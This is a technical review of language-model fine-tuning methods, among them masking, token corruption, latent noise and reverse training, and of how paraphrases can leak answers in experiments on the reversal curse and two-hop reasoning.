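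Reformatting one biography helped about as much as adding two paraphrases. Reformatting kept the facts in the same order with the same words between them, so reduced overfitting readily explains the gain, while the idea that the model learns to store facts under the person's name does not. Reduced overfitting would also fit Lee and colleagues' finding that large batches filled out with general text can replace paraphrases. Reformatting and paraphrases together did much better than either alone, so paraphrases must do more than make each copy look slightly different.

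The need for paraphrases varies. Llama 2 7B, a larger model, scored 52.0% with one wording and only 54.3% with three, while reformatting and SAM raised its single-wording score to 85.4%. On Wikipedia text about films, the two methods together gained at most 7.3 points.

Reformatting carries very little risk of leaking the answer, because an added bracket can't state a conclusion, reverse a relation or bring two facts together. Experimenters who have checked the source facts don't need to check the copies. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only whether models could recall the facts, so it is unclear whether reformatting would help with out-of-context reasoning.

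### Corrupting the words that come before

*KItCAT* describes a method that goes further and damages the words themselves. Before each pass through the data, it replaces a random selection of the input tokens, usually 10 to 30% of them, with a mask symbol or with random tokens from the vocabulary. The tokens that the model has to predict stay as they were. If $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged copy of the text $x$, the loss is

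$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_{t-1})$$

The model might have to predict that Michael Chen is the Chief Scientific Officer from the input "Michael ensures continues to lead product development like the irrigation". The input is different each time, so the model can't rely on one exact sequence of words.

Leaving the targets unchanged seems essential. Zhu and colleagues also tried an older technique that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps words throughout the text, including the part the model has to predict. Accuracy on their biographies fell from 7.1% to zero, presumably because the model was learning the errors.

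Random replacement raised Mistral 7B's average score from 17.6% to 27.7% across two technical manuals, a set of invented companies and some little-known Wikipedia subjects. Another language model did the grading. On the companies, the loss on held-out questions began to rise after about seven passes of ordinary training but stayed stable with corruption, which again points to overfitting in ordinary training. Other models improved much less. Masking raised the average from 17.8% to 19.9% for Qwen3 14B and by less than one point for Llama 2 7B.

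On the companies, corruption and tenfold rephrasing each scored about 27% alone and 43.4% together. Adding corruption to text in which a language model describes how pairs and triples of entities are related scored higher still, at 53.1%. Such text is a poor choice for two-hop tests, because the language model is asked to connect entities that the experimenter may want to keep apart.

Corruption with masks or random tokens creates no leak because, as the loss formula shows, the model predicts each token from a damaged version of the text before it, and no later text is moved earlier. Another variant fills the gaps with plausible words chosen by a second language model, which uses the text on both sides of each gap and could, in principle, copy a word from the end of a sentence to a place before the name. This variant also did worse on average than random replacement for all three models,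 so there is little reason to risk a leak by using it.

### Adding noise inside the model

Another approach leaves the text alone and disturbs the model's internal representation of it. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, tried to make this disturbance resemble the effect of real paraphrases. Their method, LaPael, works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes paraphrases of 50 to 1,000 sentences about facts other than the ones to be learned. Each paraphrase rewords the beginning of the sentence and keeps the answer at the end.
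2. The researchers insert a small network into a few early layers of the model. It multiplies the features of each token by random noise, and a mask learns to leave names largely undisturbed.
3. They train this network until the noise spreads the model's activations for a sentence in roughly the way that paraphrases of the sentence do.
4. They fine-tune the model on the new documents, without paraphrases but with the noise switched on. The model predicts the next token as usual, and they remove the noise afterwards.

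Kang and colleagues scored Vicuna 7B's answers with F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers. On three sets of short documents, LaPael scored 84.5, 91.3 and 84.8, compared with 76.1, 88.3 and 76.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 80.5, 92.3 and 81.2 for fine-tuning with ten paraphrases per document. The sentences used to train the noise don't account for the gain, since fine-tuning the model directly on paraphrases of them before the new documents brought no consistent improvement.

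These scores are weak evidence about inference, because GPT-4 wrote the short documents from the test questions and answers. For the question "Who was the Super Bowl 50 MVP?", the training text was "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller." Kang and colleagues did this on purpose, to keep the reversal curse from affecting their measurements. It is a reasonable way to test recall, but in a reasoning experiment it would give the model the answer directly.

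LaPael's gains were smaller on unedited documents. On Wikipedia articles about 2024 films, it raised F1 from 28.8 to 32.6. Untrained random noise reached 32.4, so training the noise made little difference there. On articles about 2024 events, LaPael raised F1 from 39.6 to 46.5, while random noise reached 43.8. Kang and colleagues did not compare LaPael with paraphrases on these articles.

The noise adds no written conclusions and keeps the order of the text. A generator still writes some sentences, but only about other facts. An experimenter would need to check that those facts include none of the tested ones, which is much easier than reading every paraphrase of every tested fact.

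### Reconstructing masked text

The highest scores without paraphrases come from training that hides part of a document and has the model restore it. Pan and colleagues took the idea from diffusion language models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned a diffusion model called LLaDA on their datasets and found that it needed few or no paraphrases. They then designed a similar method, masked fine-tuning, for models that process text from left to right.

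Each training example has two parts. The prompt contains a copy of the document with between 5 and 95% of its tokens masked, along with an instruction to recover the original. The complete original follows as the target, and only the target counts towards the loss. The model gets a differently masked copy each time. Leaving out the instruction, the loss for a document of $T$ tokens is essentially

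$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_T, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The table shows the word-overlap scores on forward and then backward questions for models of about the same size, all trained without paraphrases.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | LLaDA 8B, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.374 / 0.000 | 0.658 / 0.949 | 0.873 / 0.913 |
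| Description, then name | 0.017 / 0.027 | 0.992 / 0.923 | 0.864 / 0.790 |
| Biographies | 0.121 / 0.002 | 0.971 / 0.598 | 0.892 / 0.696 |
| Wikipedia | 0.377 / 0.282 | 0.980 / 0.930 | 0.908 / 0.778 |

On the Wikipedia articles, masked Llama's forward score was 0.980 without paraphrases, while ordinary training reached only 0.685 with ten paraphrases per article. Adding paraphrases to masked training lowered the masked score to 0.905. Paraphrases clearly improved masked Llama's forward score on only one dataset, the one that puts the name before the description, where it rose from 0.658 to 0.969.

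Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy of the document with random tokens, the input still varied from one example to the next, but performance fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving the copy unmasked also failed, because the model could repeat the answer from the prompt. The model apparently has to see part of the document and supply the rest.

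The share of tokens hidden during training also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to fill in blanks, with 15% of tokens selected for prediction as in the older model BERT, and it couldn't answer most questions about the biographies. It did well on birth dates and fields of study, but poorly on facts made of several related words. To restore "Bellevue", it could rely on the "WA" next to it and ignore the person's name. Masking up to 95% of the tokens often hides that clue too.

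Masked fine-tuning adds no machine-written sentences, so it might seem to solve the leak problem. For backward questions it does the opposite. For a fact such as the one about Daphne Barrington, the prompt often hides the name and shows part of the description, and the model then has to predict the name. In the notation used earlier for the reversal curse, the loss now contains a term close to

$$-\log p(A \mid \text{[masked] is } B)$$

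Pan and colleagues themselves attribute the improvement to the masked copy, which lets later words help predict earlier ones, and experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues support this explanation. The score of 0.930 on Wikipedia's backward questions is a good result for anyone who wants a model to learn new articles, but it is therefore not evidence that the model inferred a reversal. LLaDA's backward scores have the same problem, but the forward scores do not, because ordinary training already trains a model to predict the second item after the first.

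An auditor who reads only the documents would miss this leak, because every sentence keeps its original order. The auditor has to check the complete training example, including the prompt, to see which words the model predicts and what context it has for each prediction.

In two-hop tests, masked training also requires keeping the person in the question and the answer out of the same document, whatever their order. With left-to-right training, "Showing is the birthplace of Hay, Russ's spouse" did little harm because Russ came after the town, Showing. With masked training, the prompt can show Russ and hide the town, so the model learns to produce Showing from Russ. If the two facts stay in separate documents, masking creates no such link, and an experimenter could use masking in place of paraphrases.

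## How paraphrases reverse a relation

A generator can't write thirty versions of a sentence with synonyms alone, so it also reorders the words. Pan and colleagues list four ordinary ways to put the second item of a fact before the first: using the passive voice, moving a phrase to the front of the sentence, placing a description next to the name it describes, and swapping clauses. Any of these can leak the answer in a reversal test.

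### One fact reworded three ways

One source fact is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the backward question is "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Three natural paraphrases of the fact put her name after the film title. In the table, A stands for her name and T for the title.

| Paraphrase | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| "A Journey Through Time" was directed by Daphne Barrington. | $p(A \mid T \text{ was directed by})$ |
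| Known for directing "A Journey Through Time", Daphne Barrington is a filmmaker. | $p(A \mid \text{Known for directing } T)$ |
| Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". It was Daphne Barrington who made the film. | $p(A \mid A \text{ directed } T \text{. It was})$ |

The passive sentence and the fronted description clearly leak the answer, because the model has to produce the name from the title alone.

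The two-sentence paraphrase is ambiguous. The name follows the title there too, but the model can copy it from the first sentence. How much it learns about the title depends on how well it copies. Training changes the model's score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave that token, and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. Suppose a model that has seen only the title gives "Daphne" a probability of 0.001. The push towards "Daphne" then has a size of 0.999. If copying has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and some of that goes into better copying. A weak link from title to name could still form, so it takes an experiment to find out whether such sentences leak the answer in practice.

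### Thirty paraphrases in one order

Berglund and colleagues kept all three kinds of sentence out of the training documents for the facts they tested. Each document was a short text about one celebrity, which GPT-4 wrote by filling in a template that fixed the positions of the name and the description. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington, known far and wide for being the acclaimed director of…". In another group of 30, the description always came first, as in "Known for being [description], [name] now enjoys a quiet life". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, so each group had 900 documents.

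The same template can be safe for one group of facts and leak the answer for the other. "Known for being [description], [name] now enjoys a quiet life" preserves the order of a fact that gives the description first. Daphne Barrington's source fact starts with her name, so the template would reverse its order, like the fronted description in the table.

The researchers tested each fact with ten wordings not used in training. On description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. On name-first facts, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when given the name, and the right name 0.0% of the time when given the description. The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

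A model could score zero and still have learned a link too weak to produce the answer. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, after prompts that gave the description. They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models had learned nothing measurable about the reverse direction from thirty order-preserving paraphrases.

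The remaining 30 celebrities each appeared in both orders, 30 times per order, in separate documents. These documents made up half of the training set. This group was meant to teach the models the general pattern that facts come in both orders. The models had probably seen this pattern in pretraining but might not have applied it to invented facts. The researchers did not test the models on this group because its training text directly answered the backward questions.

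The extra group did not help the model reverse facts about the other celebrities, and backward accuracy also stayed near zero when the researchers enlarged the dataset to 40,000 examples. This suggests that paraphrasing one fact in the reverse order does little to help a model reverse a different fact.

The order of an instruction can matter in the same way. Berglund and colleagues also trained Llama models on instructions for how to answer 1,100 questions. For 1,000 of these, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. The models were then tested on the other 100. When the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", accuracy was above 80%. When they had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", it was below 7%, which the researchers attributed to chance. A paraphrase generator could easily swap one form for the other. If the source text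 puts the answer first, a paraphrase that puts the question first would supply the missing question-to-answer order.

Backward questions also have to be open-ended. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on facts about the same kind of fictitious celebrities. When the training facts put the name first, the models produced the right name from the description between 0.3% and 3.9% of the time. When choosing the name from four options, they were right between 64.8% and 78.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

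A list of options lets the model work in the trained order, by recalling the description for each name and comparing it with the question. Lin and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. On backward questions about name-first facts, between 82% and 97% of the facts they wrote began with a name. With description-first facts, the models had not learned to go from name to description. Their multiple-choice accuracy on these facts was close to chance, even for descriptions from which they could usually produce the name unaided.

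A model can therefore do well on multiple-choice backward questions without any reversed sentence in its training data. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand that the name and the description belong to the same person, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. In an open-ended test, paraphrases that keep the original order leave the score near zero, so a correct answer is much more likely to have come from a paraphrase that changes the order.

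### When the name comes back later

In a companion to their study of biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether it matters that a model can copy the name. They again used 100,000 invented people, but this time they gave the model facts and asked for the name. The hardest questions included only a birth date, which several people might share. The easiest included all six facts and asked only for a first name. As before, they trained the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

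When each biography began with the person's name, accuracy was near zero even on the easiest questions. Using five wordings per person and shuffling the sentences did not help, and neither did mixing the questions and answers into pretraining. The models had seen questions that went from facts to names for 50,000 people, but did not learn to name the others from their facts. Berglund and colleagues' both-orders group had also failed to help, on a much smaller scale. The result was the same for models about 5.5 times larger and for datasets with millions of people.

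Allen-Zhu and Li then moved the name later in the text. In one version, the first sentence gave the birth date of "the person", and the second gave the name and birth city. In others, the name first appeared in the third sentence or at the very end, as in "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". Accuracy improved only in these versions, where at least one fact came before the name first appeared. The researchers point out that the task is then no longer a reversal, because the model has been trained to predict the name from facts.

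One of the unsuccessful versions is relevant to the second mention of Daphne Barrington. It gave each person five differently worded biographies, shuffled the six sentences in each, and started every sentence with the person's full name. By the last sentence of a biography, the model had read five facts and then had to predict the name again. Over the five biographies, most facts about a person would have come before the name several times. Accuracy was still near zero, probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence, and so predicting it again taught the model very little about the facts in between.

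The Tereshkova example suggested that every mention of a name counts, but that rule is therefore stricter than this evidence requires. It is still sensible, because the result depends on the model being able to copy the whole answer from an earlier mention. If the training software cuts a long document just before the second sentence, the model can't see the earlier mention, and the second sentence becomes an ordinary leak. The same could happen if a paraphrase first calls her "Barrington" and gives her full name only after the film title, because the model would have to produce "Daphne" without having read it.

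In an online discussion of the reversal-curse paper, one commenter predicted that even a pronoun would be enough for models to learn the reverse direction. In the commenter's example, the source fact about Daphne Barrington is followed by a sentence that begins with "She" and mentions a sequel she "also wrote and directed". The "She" comes after the film title and clearly refers to Barrington. The paper's authors replied that text of the form "A is B. A is also C" contains both orders, so the reversal curse does not apply to it. The commenter objected that a pronoun isn't literally the name, and asked whether training on text that stopped at "She" would remove the effect.

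The biographies that Pan and colleagues used come close to testing this. Each begins with a full name and then uses pronouns. One opens with Curtis Chase Emley's name and birthday, and its next sentence begins "His life journey started in Elk Grove". The Llama and Qwen models had already had ordinary pretraining, so they should have been able to identify who "his" refers to. After training on five order-preserving paraphrases per person, all four models scored between 0.001 and 0.003 when asked for the name of a person with three given attributes. Predicting "His" depends on the person's gender and on the text still being about the same person, but it doesn't require recalling the name.

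These results count against the commenter's prediction. They also suggest that the authors' reply was cautious, since text that technically contains both orders may still teach a model nothing about the reverse. That caution makes sense when designing an experiment, because if a model answered backward questions after training on such text, nobody could be sure it had inferred the reversal.

### The same articles with two kinds of paraphrase

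Real documents are less tidy than templates and six-sentence biographies. They repeat names, refer back to earlier events and often state a fact more than once, but even this often doesn't give a model enough text in both directions. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after each one. GPT-4 produced the following sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

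Pan and colleagues measured most directly what paraphrases do to real text. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make two sets of paraphrases of the same Wikipedia articles. In one prompt, they told the model to replace words with synonyms and strictly forbade it to change the order of the information. In the other, they told it to change the order of words, sentences and paragraphs, and included an example that turned "The cat was chasing the dog" into "The dog was being chased by the cat".

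For example, one original article begins "Masjid Al-Taqwa was a mosque located in Altadena, California". The order-preserving paraphrase replaces "located" with "situated", while the order-changing paraphrase begins "Located in Altadena, California, USA, Masjid Al-Taqwa stood on Lake Ave". The order-changing paraphrase trains the model to produce the mosque's name after "Altadena". One of the backward questions, "Altadena was home to which mosque in the United States?", requires the same order.

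To sort the questions, the researchers had o3-mini pick out keywords from each question and answer, then compared where the keywords appeared in the original article. The table gives the backward scores, measured as before by word overlap.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No paraphrases | Order-preserving paraphrases | Order-changing paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.127 | 0.282 | 0.396 | 0.628 |
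| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.231 | 0.371 | 0.414 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.243 | 0.353 | 0.418 | 0.639 |

Paraphrases that changed the order raised every model's backward score by 0.21 to 0.23 compared with order-preserving paraphrases. Most of this gain must come from the order itself. If it came simply from more varied text, forward scores should have risen by a similar amount, but they rose by less than 0.05. For Llama 3.1 8B, the forward score rose from 0.685 to 0.721.

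An experimenter who used the order-changing set without checking it might conclude that Llama 3.1 8B had learned to reverse more than half of the facts. The prompt for that set explicitly asked for a new order, as some experimenters' prompts do, so the comparison does not show how often a generator reorders facts when told only to vary the wording.

Order-changing paraphrases raised backward scores almost to the level of forward scores. The remaining gap may be partly because each rewrite reverses only some of the pairs in an article. In the mosque example, Altadena moves in front of the name, but the street, the school opposite and the fire that destroyed the building still come after it. This paraphrase would not help a model name the mosque when given the fire, though another rewrite might put the fire before the name.

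Order-preserving paraphrases also raised the backward scores a little, by between 0.04 and 0.11. On the invented name-first facts they had almost no effect, and Llama 3.1 8B went only from 0.000 to 0.004. Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but several features of natural articles could account for it:

- **Scoring.** Some trained models answered a question by reciting most of an article, which can earn full marks for word overlap without singling out the answer. Models that learned the articles better from paraphrases would do this more successfully.
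- **Extra clues.** The question-writing prompt asked for ample context. A backward question may therefore mention something that comes before the answer in the article, and the model can work forward from there.
- **Earlier knowledge.** The models already scored between 0.127 and 0.243 before fine-tuning. They could guess some answers from general knowledge, and learning more about the subject may improve the guesses.
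- **Repetition.** An article about a hockey tournament begins by calling the 2024-25 Men's FIH Hockey Nations Cup "the third edition of the Men's FIH Hockey Nations Cup". The name therefore comes both before and after "third edition".

Repetition is probably the least important of these, because the model can usually copy the repeated name, and in the biographies it learned almost nothing from such repeats. The generator may also have reordered a few facts despite its instructions, although people checked the paraphrases and replaced invalid ones. For these reasons, a backward score of 0.396 on Wikipedia articles is poor evidence that a model has inferred reversals. The baseline is the 0.282 that the same model reached without paraphrases, not zero.

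### Reversing the text without rewording it

Paraphrases that change the order of a sentence also change its wording. Reverse training changes only the order, so it shows how much changing the order can achieve by itself. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once back to front. The model reads both versions from left to right, so in the reversed copy it has to predict the start of the original sentence from its end.

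They tried several ways of reversing a sentence. The simplest reverses all the words, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another uses software to find names and keeps the words within each name in their normal order. A third cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses the order of the segments, but not the words within them. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on fictitious celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. An answer counted as correct if the exact name or description appeared near the start of the reply.

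| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts, backward questions | Description-first facts, backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed in segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The reversed copies raised backward accuracy on name-first facts from zero to nearly 100%, even though they were ungrammatical and no generator wrote any of the text. Forward accuracy hardly changed, so the copies did not damage what the model learned from the originals. Because the tested conclusion never appeared as an English sentence, an audit that searched only for statements such as "The director is Daphne Barrington" would have missed the leak.

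The reversed copy helps only if it keeps the answer in the form the test requires. Keeping names intact is enough when the answer is a name. But on description-first facts, the model has to produce a long description, and this method still scrambles descriptions. When the text was reversed in random segments instead, a smaller model's accuracy on those questions rose from 10.7% to 70.7% as the maximum segment length increased from 5 to 25 tokens.

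The effect is sharper in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. When pretraining included the questions and answers and the question gave all six facts, a model trained on copies with the word order fully reversed gave the right last name 99.3% of the time, but never the right full name. When the reversed copies kept names intact, the model gave the right full name 99.0% of the time, but the right last name alone only 0.3% of the time. The last name comes first in the fully reversed copies, but after the first and middle names in the others, and the model apparently can't produce it without writing those first.

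The form of the answer therefore matters in an audit. A paraphrase that puts only "Barrington" after the film title may leak the answer to a test that accepts a surname, but help little on a test that requires "Daphne Barrington".

Golovneva and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn reversal as a general skill. They pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text in both directions, then fine-tuned it on the celebrity facts in their original order only. It answered none of the backward questions about name-first facts. When the fine-tuning text also included reversed copies that kept names intact, it answered 78.3% of them. Pretraining on reversed text did not carry over to new facts, so an experimenter has to check the training text for the tested facts themselves.

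The experiments don't show how many reversed sentences a dataset can contain before backward scores start to rise, because they compare training sets that keep the order with sets designed to change it. Pan and colleagues used the version that keeps names intact as a comparison for their own method, and their four models scored only between 0.079 and 0.125 on backward questions about name-first facts. Their different models and scoring method may explain the low scores, but another possible reason is that they reversed only one wording of each fact. A reversed fact may need varied phrasing just as an ordinary one does. If so, one passive sentence among thirty order-preserving paraphrases might leak very little, while a generator that reversed ten of them in ten different ways could leak a lot.

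## How paraphrases join facts that were meant to stay apart

A generated text can reverse a relation using a single fact. To leak the answer to a two-hop question, it usually has to combine two facts, which the generator can do only if it has access to both.

### Where the second fact comes from

Suppose an experimenter gives a language model the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" and asks for thirty rewordings. Hay's birthplace, Showing, is invented, so the model could add it only by a lucky guess. The risk begins when the experimenter wants more natural text, gives the model a list of facts about the couple and asks for a news story. Most writers would mention that Hay comes from Showing, and the model probably will too.

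The story might contain "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." When a model trains on it, the part of the loss that concerns the town is

$$-\log p(\text{Showing} \mid \text{Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in})$$

Two names come before the town, and either one is enough to predict it. If every text about Hay's birthplace also mentions Russ, the model can lower its loss by linking the town to Hay, to Russ or to both. In Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, the model could likewise link a fact to the person's name or to the other facts that came between them.

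If the second fact is real, the generator may already have learned it in training. When rewording a sentence about Nadia's love of Scala, it could easily describe Scala as the language that Martin Odersky created, which would leak the answer to a question about who created Nadia's favourite language. BRACE is a training method that attaches descriptions to names, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". When testing it, Shi had to prevent such leaks by removing every description that contained the answer to a test question.

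### The same facts apart and together

The main evidence on joined facts comes from experiments by Balesni and colleagues with 693 invented trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. The 450 trios used for teaching also came with two-hop questions, answered once with written steps and once without. The 243 test trios appeared only as single facts, each written as a question and answer. Templates put every question and answer into 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples. Templates add no facts beyond those the experimenter puts in, so the two facts about each test trio stayed in separate examples.

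The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data for one pass. All four learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their answers were no better than chance when they couldn't. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct town with the loss on towns shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so these models did not have even a weak preference for the right answer.

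They then retrained Llama with both facts about each trio in the same document and changed nothing else. The marriage always came before the birthplace. Llama now answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps.

Ordinary documents often have other material between related facts, so the researchers also tried adding filler. One kind gave more details about the couple, such as their heights and their shared love of climbing. The other added facts about other couples, listing all the marriages first and then all the birthplaces.

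| Where the two facts appeared | Accuracy without written steps | Loss on the correct town |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Chance | Same as for a random town |
| One document, next to each other | Above chance | Better than random |
| One document, with details about the couple between them | About as high as without the details | Better than random |
| One document, with 3 other couples | Lower, but above chance | Better than random |
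| One document, with 10 other couples | Chance | Better than random |

Putting the two facts in different sentences is therefore not enough for a document to pass an audit, and neither is chance accuracy on the two-hop questions. Even with ten other couples in each document, the model learned something about the right town that it didn't learn when the two facts were in separate documents.

### A direct link or easier reasoning

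It is unclear what Llama learned from the joined documents. Balesni and colleagues describe the result as successful latent reasoning, meaning reasoning without written steps, and conclude that models combine facts more easily when they have seen them together. But they tentatively explain the result by a direct link from Russ to Showing, and a model that uses such a link isn't combining facts. They make the same distinction in their conclusion, where they warn that success on real-world questions may reflect "facts co-occurring in training data rather than genuine compositional reasoning".

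Most of the results in the table fit both readings. If the model learned a direct link, details about climbing should do little harm because they add no competing town, but other couples should weaken the link because their towns also follow Russ's name. If the model combined the facts, a longer list of couples could make the right pair harder to find. A direct link could also explain the better-than-random loss with ten other couples, because it could make the right town more likely while being too weak to change the model's first choice.

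Swapping the sentences would be more informative. In "Hay was born in Showing. Russ is married to Hay", the word order within each sentence is unchanged, but Showing now comes before Russ. The direct-link reading predicts that accuracy will fall to chance, since the model never has to predict the town after seeing Russ. If being in the same document makes the facts easier to combine, accuracy should stay above chance. The experimenter would need to check that the model can still name Russ's spouse, because during training it could copy "Hay" from the first sentence instead of learning the marriage.

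Balesni and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They kept the marriage sentence first to avoid the reversal curse, but swapping the sentences reverses neither fact. The swap removes only the prediction of Showing from Russ, so their precaution makes most sense if the direct link matters.

Changing the model's internal activations could also distinguish the two readings. If the model uses Hay to find the town, replacing its internal representation of Hay with that of another spouse should change the answer to that spouse's birthplace. If the model goes directly from Russ to the town, the replacement should make little difference.

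Some evidence shows that models can combine facts they see together, but it comes from facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave a Llama model they had not fine-tuned the facts about the tested trio and ten others in random order, and it answered some two-hop questions without writing out steps. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three newer large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined two or three facts in the prompt at least 94% of the time with their reasoning mode turned off. When they had to combine two real facts from memory, they succeeded only 37 to 64% of the time, although they knew every fact. A model can see the facts in its prompt while it answers, so the prompt results don't show what it learns from a training document it can no longer see.

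Training on joined text may also help a model recall facts together. *EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained models on 1,800 short stories, either whole or cut into separate sentences. Each model had to write out the whole story before answering a question about it, such as how many times Tom went fishing. Models trained on whole stories did much better because they recalled the stories more accurately. When recall was correct, models trained on separate sentences reasoned roughly as well as those trained on whole stories. Better recall is unlikely to explain the result with Russ and Hay, though, because the models trained on separate documents had learned both facts.

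The direct link is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as easier reasoning, and it is simpler. Until a test distinguishes the two explanations, a correct two-hop answer after training on joined documents is not good evidence that a model combined two facts.

### One invented fact and one real fact

Documents that join the two facts can't explain Llama's 20% accuracy on two-hop questions in the experiment where it learned Nadia's favourite programming language. Nadia is invented, so no pretraining document could connect her to Scala's release year. The fine-tuning text connected her only to Scala, and the researchers used no paraphrases that might have added the year.

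A model might still do well by guessing common answers. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on each correct answer with the loss on answers shuffled among the same questions, and the correct answers had much lower loss. The result averages 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, with 63 kinds of question, so it doesn't depend on one favourable topic, although accuracy varied widely between topics.

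Shi repeated the test with 18 sets and 1,380 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 17% accuracy for Llama 3 8B and 11% for Qwen2.5 7B. Shi then added a term to the training loss that makes the model's internal state after a phrase like "Nadia's favourite programming language" resemble its state when it reads "Scala" in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose to 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen. The models scored 67% and 66% when the question named the real item, so the new term closed more than half the gap for both. The added training used descriptions of the invented fact and no two-hop questions, so the gain doesn't come from text that states the answers.

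These results support Balesni and colleagues' proposed explanation for why models don't combine two invented facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output "Hay". To answer the two-hop question, it has to use Hay internally to look up the second fact, and a representation that works well for outputting the name may work poorly for that lookup.

It is still unclear why the model could sometimes use Scala, which is also the output of a newly learned fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small model from scratch on symbolic facts, showing it every fact by itself and some facts in two-hop examples as well. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples. This held even if the first fact had appeared only by itself, though learning then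 took longer and was less complete. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

The researchers traced the failure to the upper layers. When a question requires a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. They never learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only on their own. Zhang and Chen also found that models, including a standard transformer, trained on every token of a synthetic corpus answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples.

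This pattern matches both results from Balesni and colleagues. Hay's birthplace appeared only as a single fact, so the model couldn't use it as a second step. Facts about Scala appear in many contexts in pretraining, probably including some that require the model to reach them through a description. If this explanation is right, a real fact followed by an invented one should be much harder to combine than the reverse. Balesni and colleagues say that models succeed whenever one of the two facts comes from pretraining, but they tested only an invented fact followed by a real one.

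In the mixed setup, experimenters only need to keep the invented person and the real-world answer out of the same fine-tuning text, because the two can't have appeared together in pretraining. They lose this advantage if they let the paraphrase generator add real-world facts to the invented ones.

### Two aliases in one sentence

The chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues include a two-hop test with machine-written paraphrases, and its training text puts several facts in the same sentence. Each chatbot had two aliases besides its name. Pangolin, for example, was both the assistant made by Latent and the assistant with a 64k context window, the amount of text it can take in. The test prompt used an alias, and the model had to work out which chatbot the alias referred to and do that chatbot's task.

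The training set kept the 300 paraphrased descriptions of each chatbot's task and added 200 documents linking each chatbot's name to its aliases. The researchers wrote five versions of each linking sentence and used ChatGPT to generate the rest, prompting it for much more varied sentences that included certain phrases, such as "Latent" or "64k-context". They didn't forbid additions, but their example sentences covered only names and aliases, so ChatGPT had no source for the fact that Pangolin answers in German. Berglund and colleagues report that no document containing an alias mentioned the task.

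The paper includes two of the linking documents. One recommends "the Pangolin model from Latent" to anyone who wants a 64k-context window, and the other announces that Latent has released the 64k-context window under the name Pangolin. Both documents connect Pangolin's developer with its context window. This is harmless because the test is whether the model replies in German, and neither document links Latent or the context window to German.

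The same sentences would ruin a test that asked, "Which company makes the assistant with the 64k-context window?" The experimenter would want the model to go from the context window to Pangolin and from Pangolin to Latent. Both printed sentences mention the context window before Latent, so the model could learn a direct link between the two. They would not leak the answer to the opposite question, which gives the company and asks for the size of the context window, because they mention the company after the window size. But with 200 documents per chatbot, ChatGPT probably also wrote some that mention the company before the window size.

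The demonstrations for the three untested chatbots spell out every step. In one, the model identifies Reshape's memory-efficient assistant as Barracuda, recalls that Barracuda speaks French, and replies in French. This would leak the answer if the test included Barracuda.

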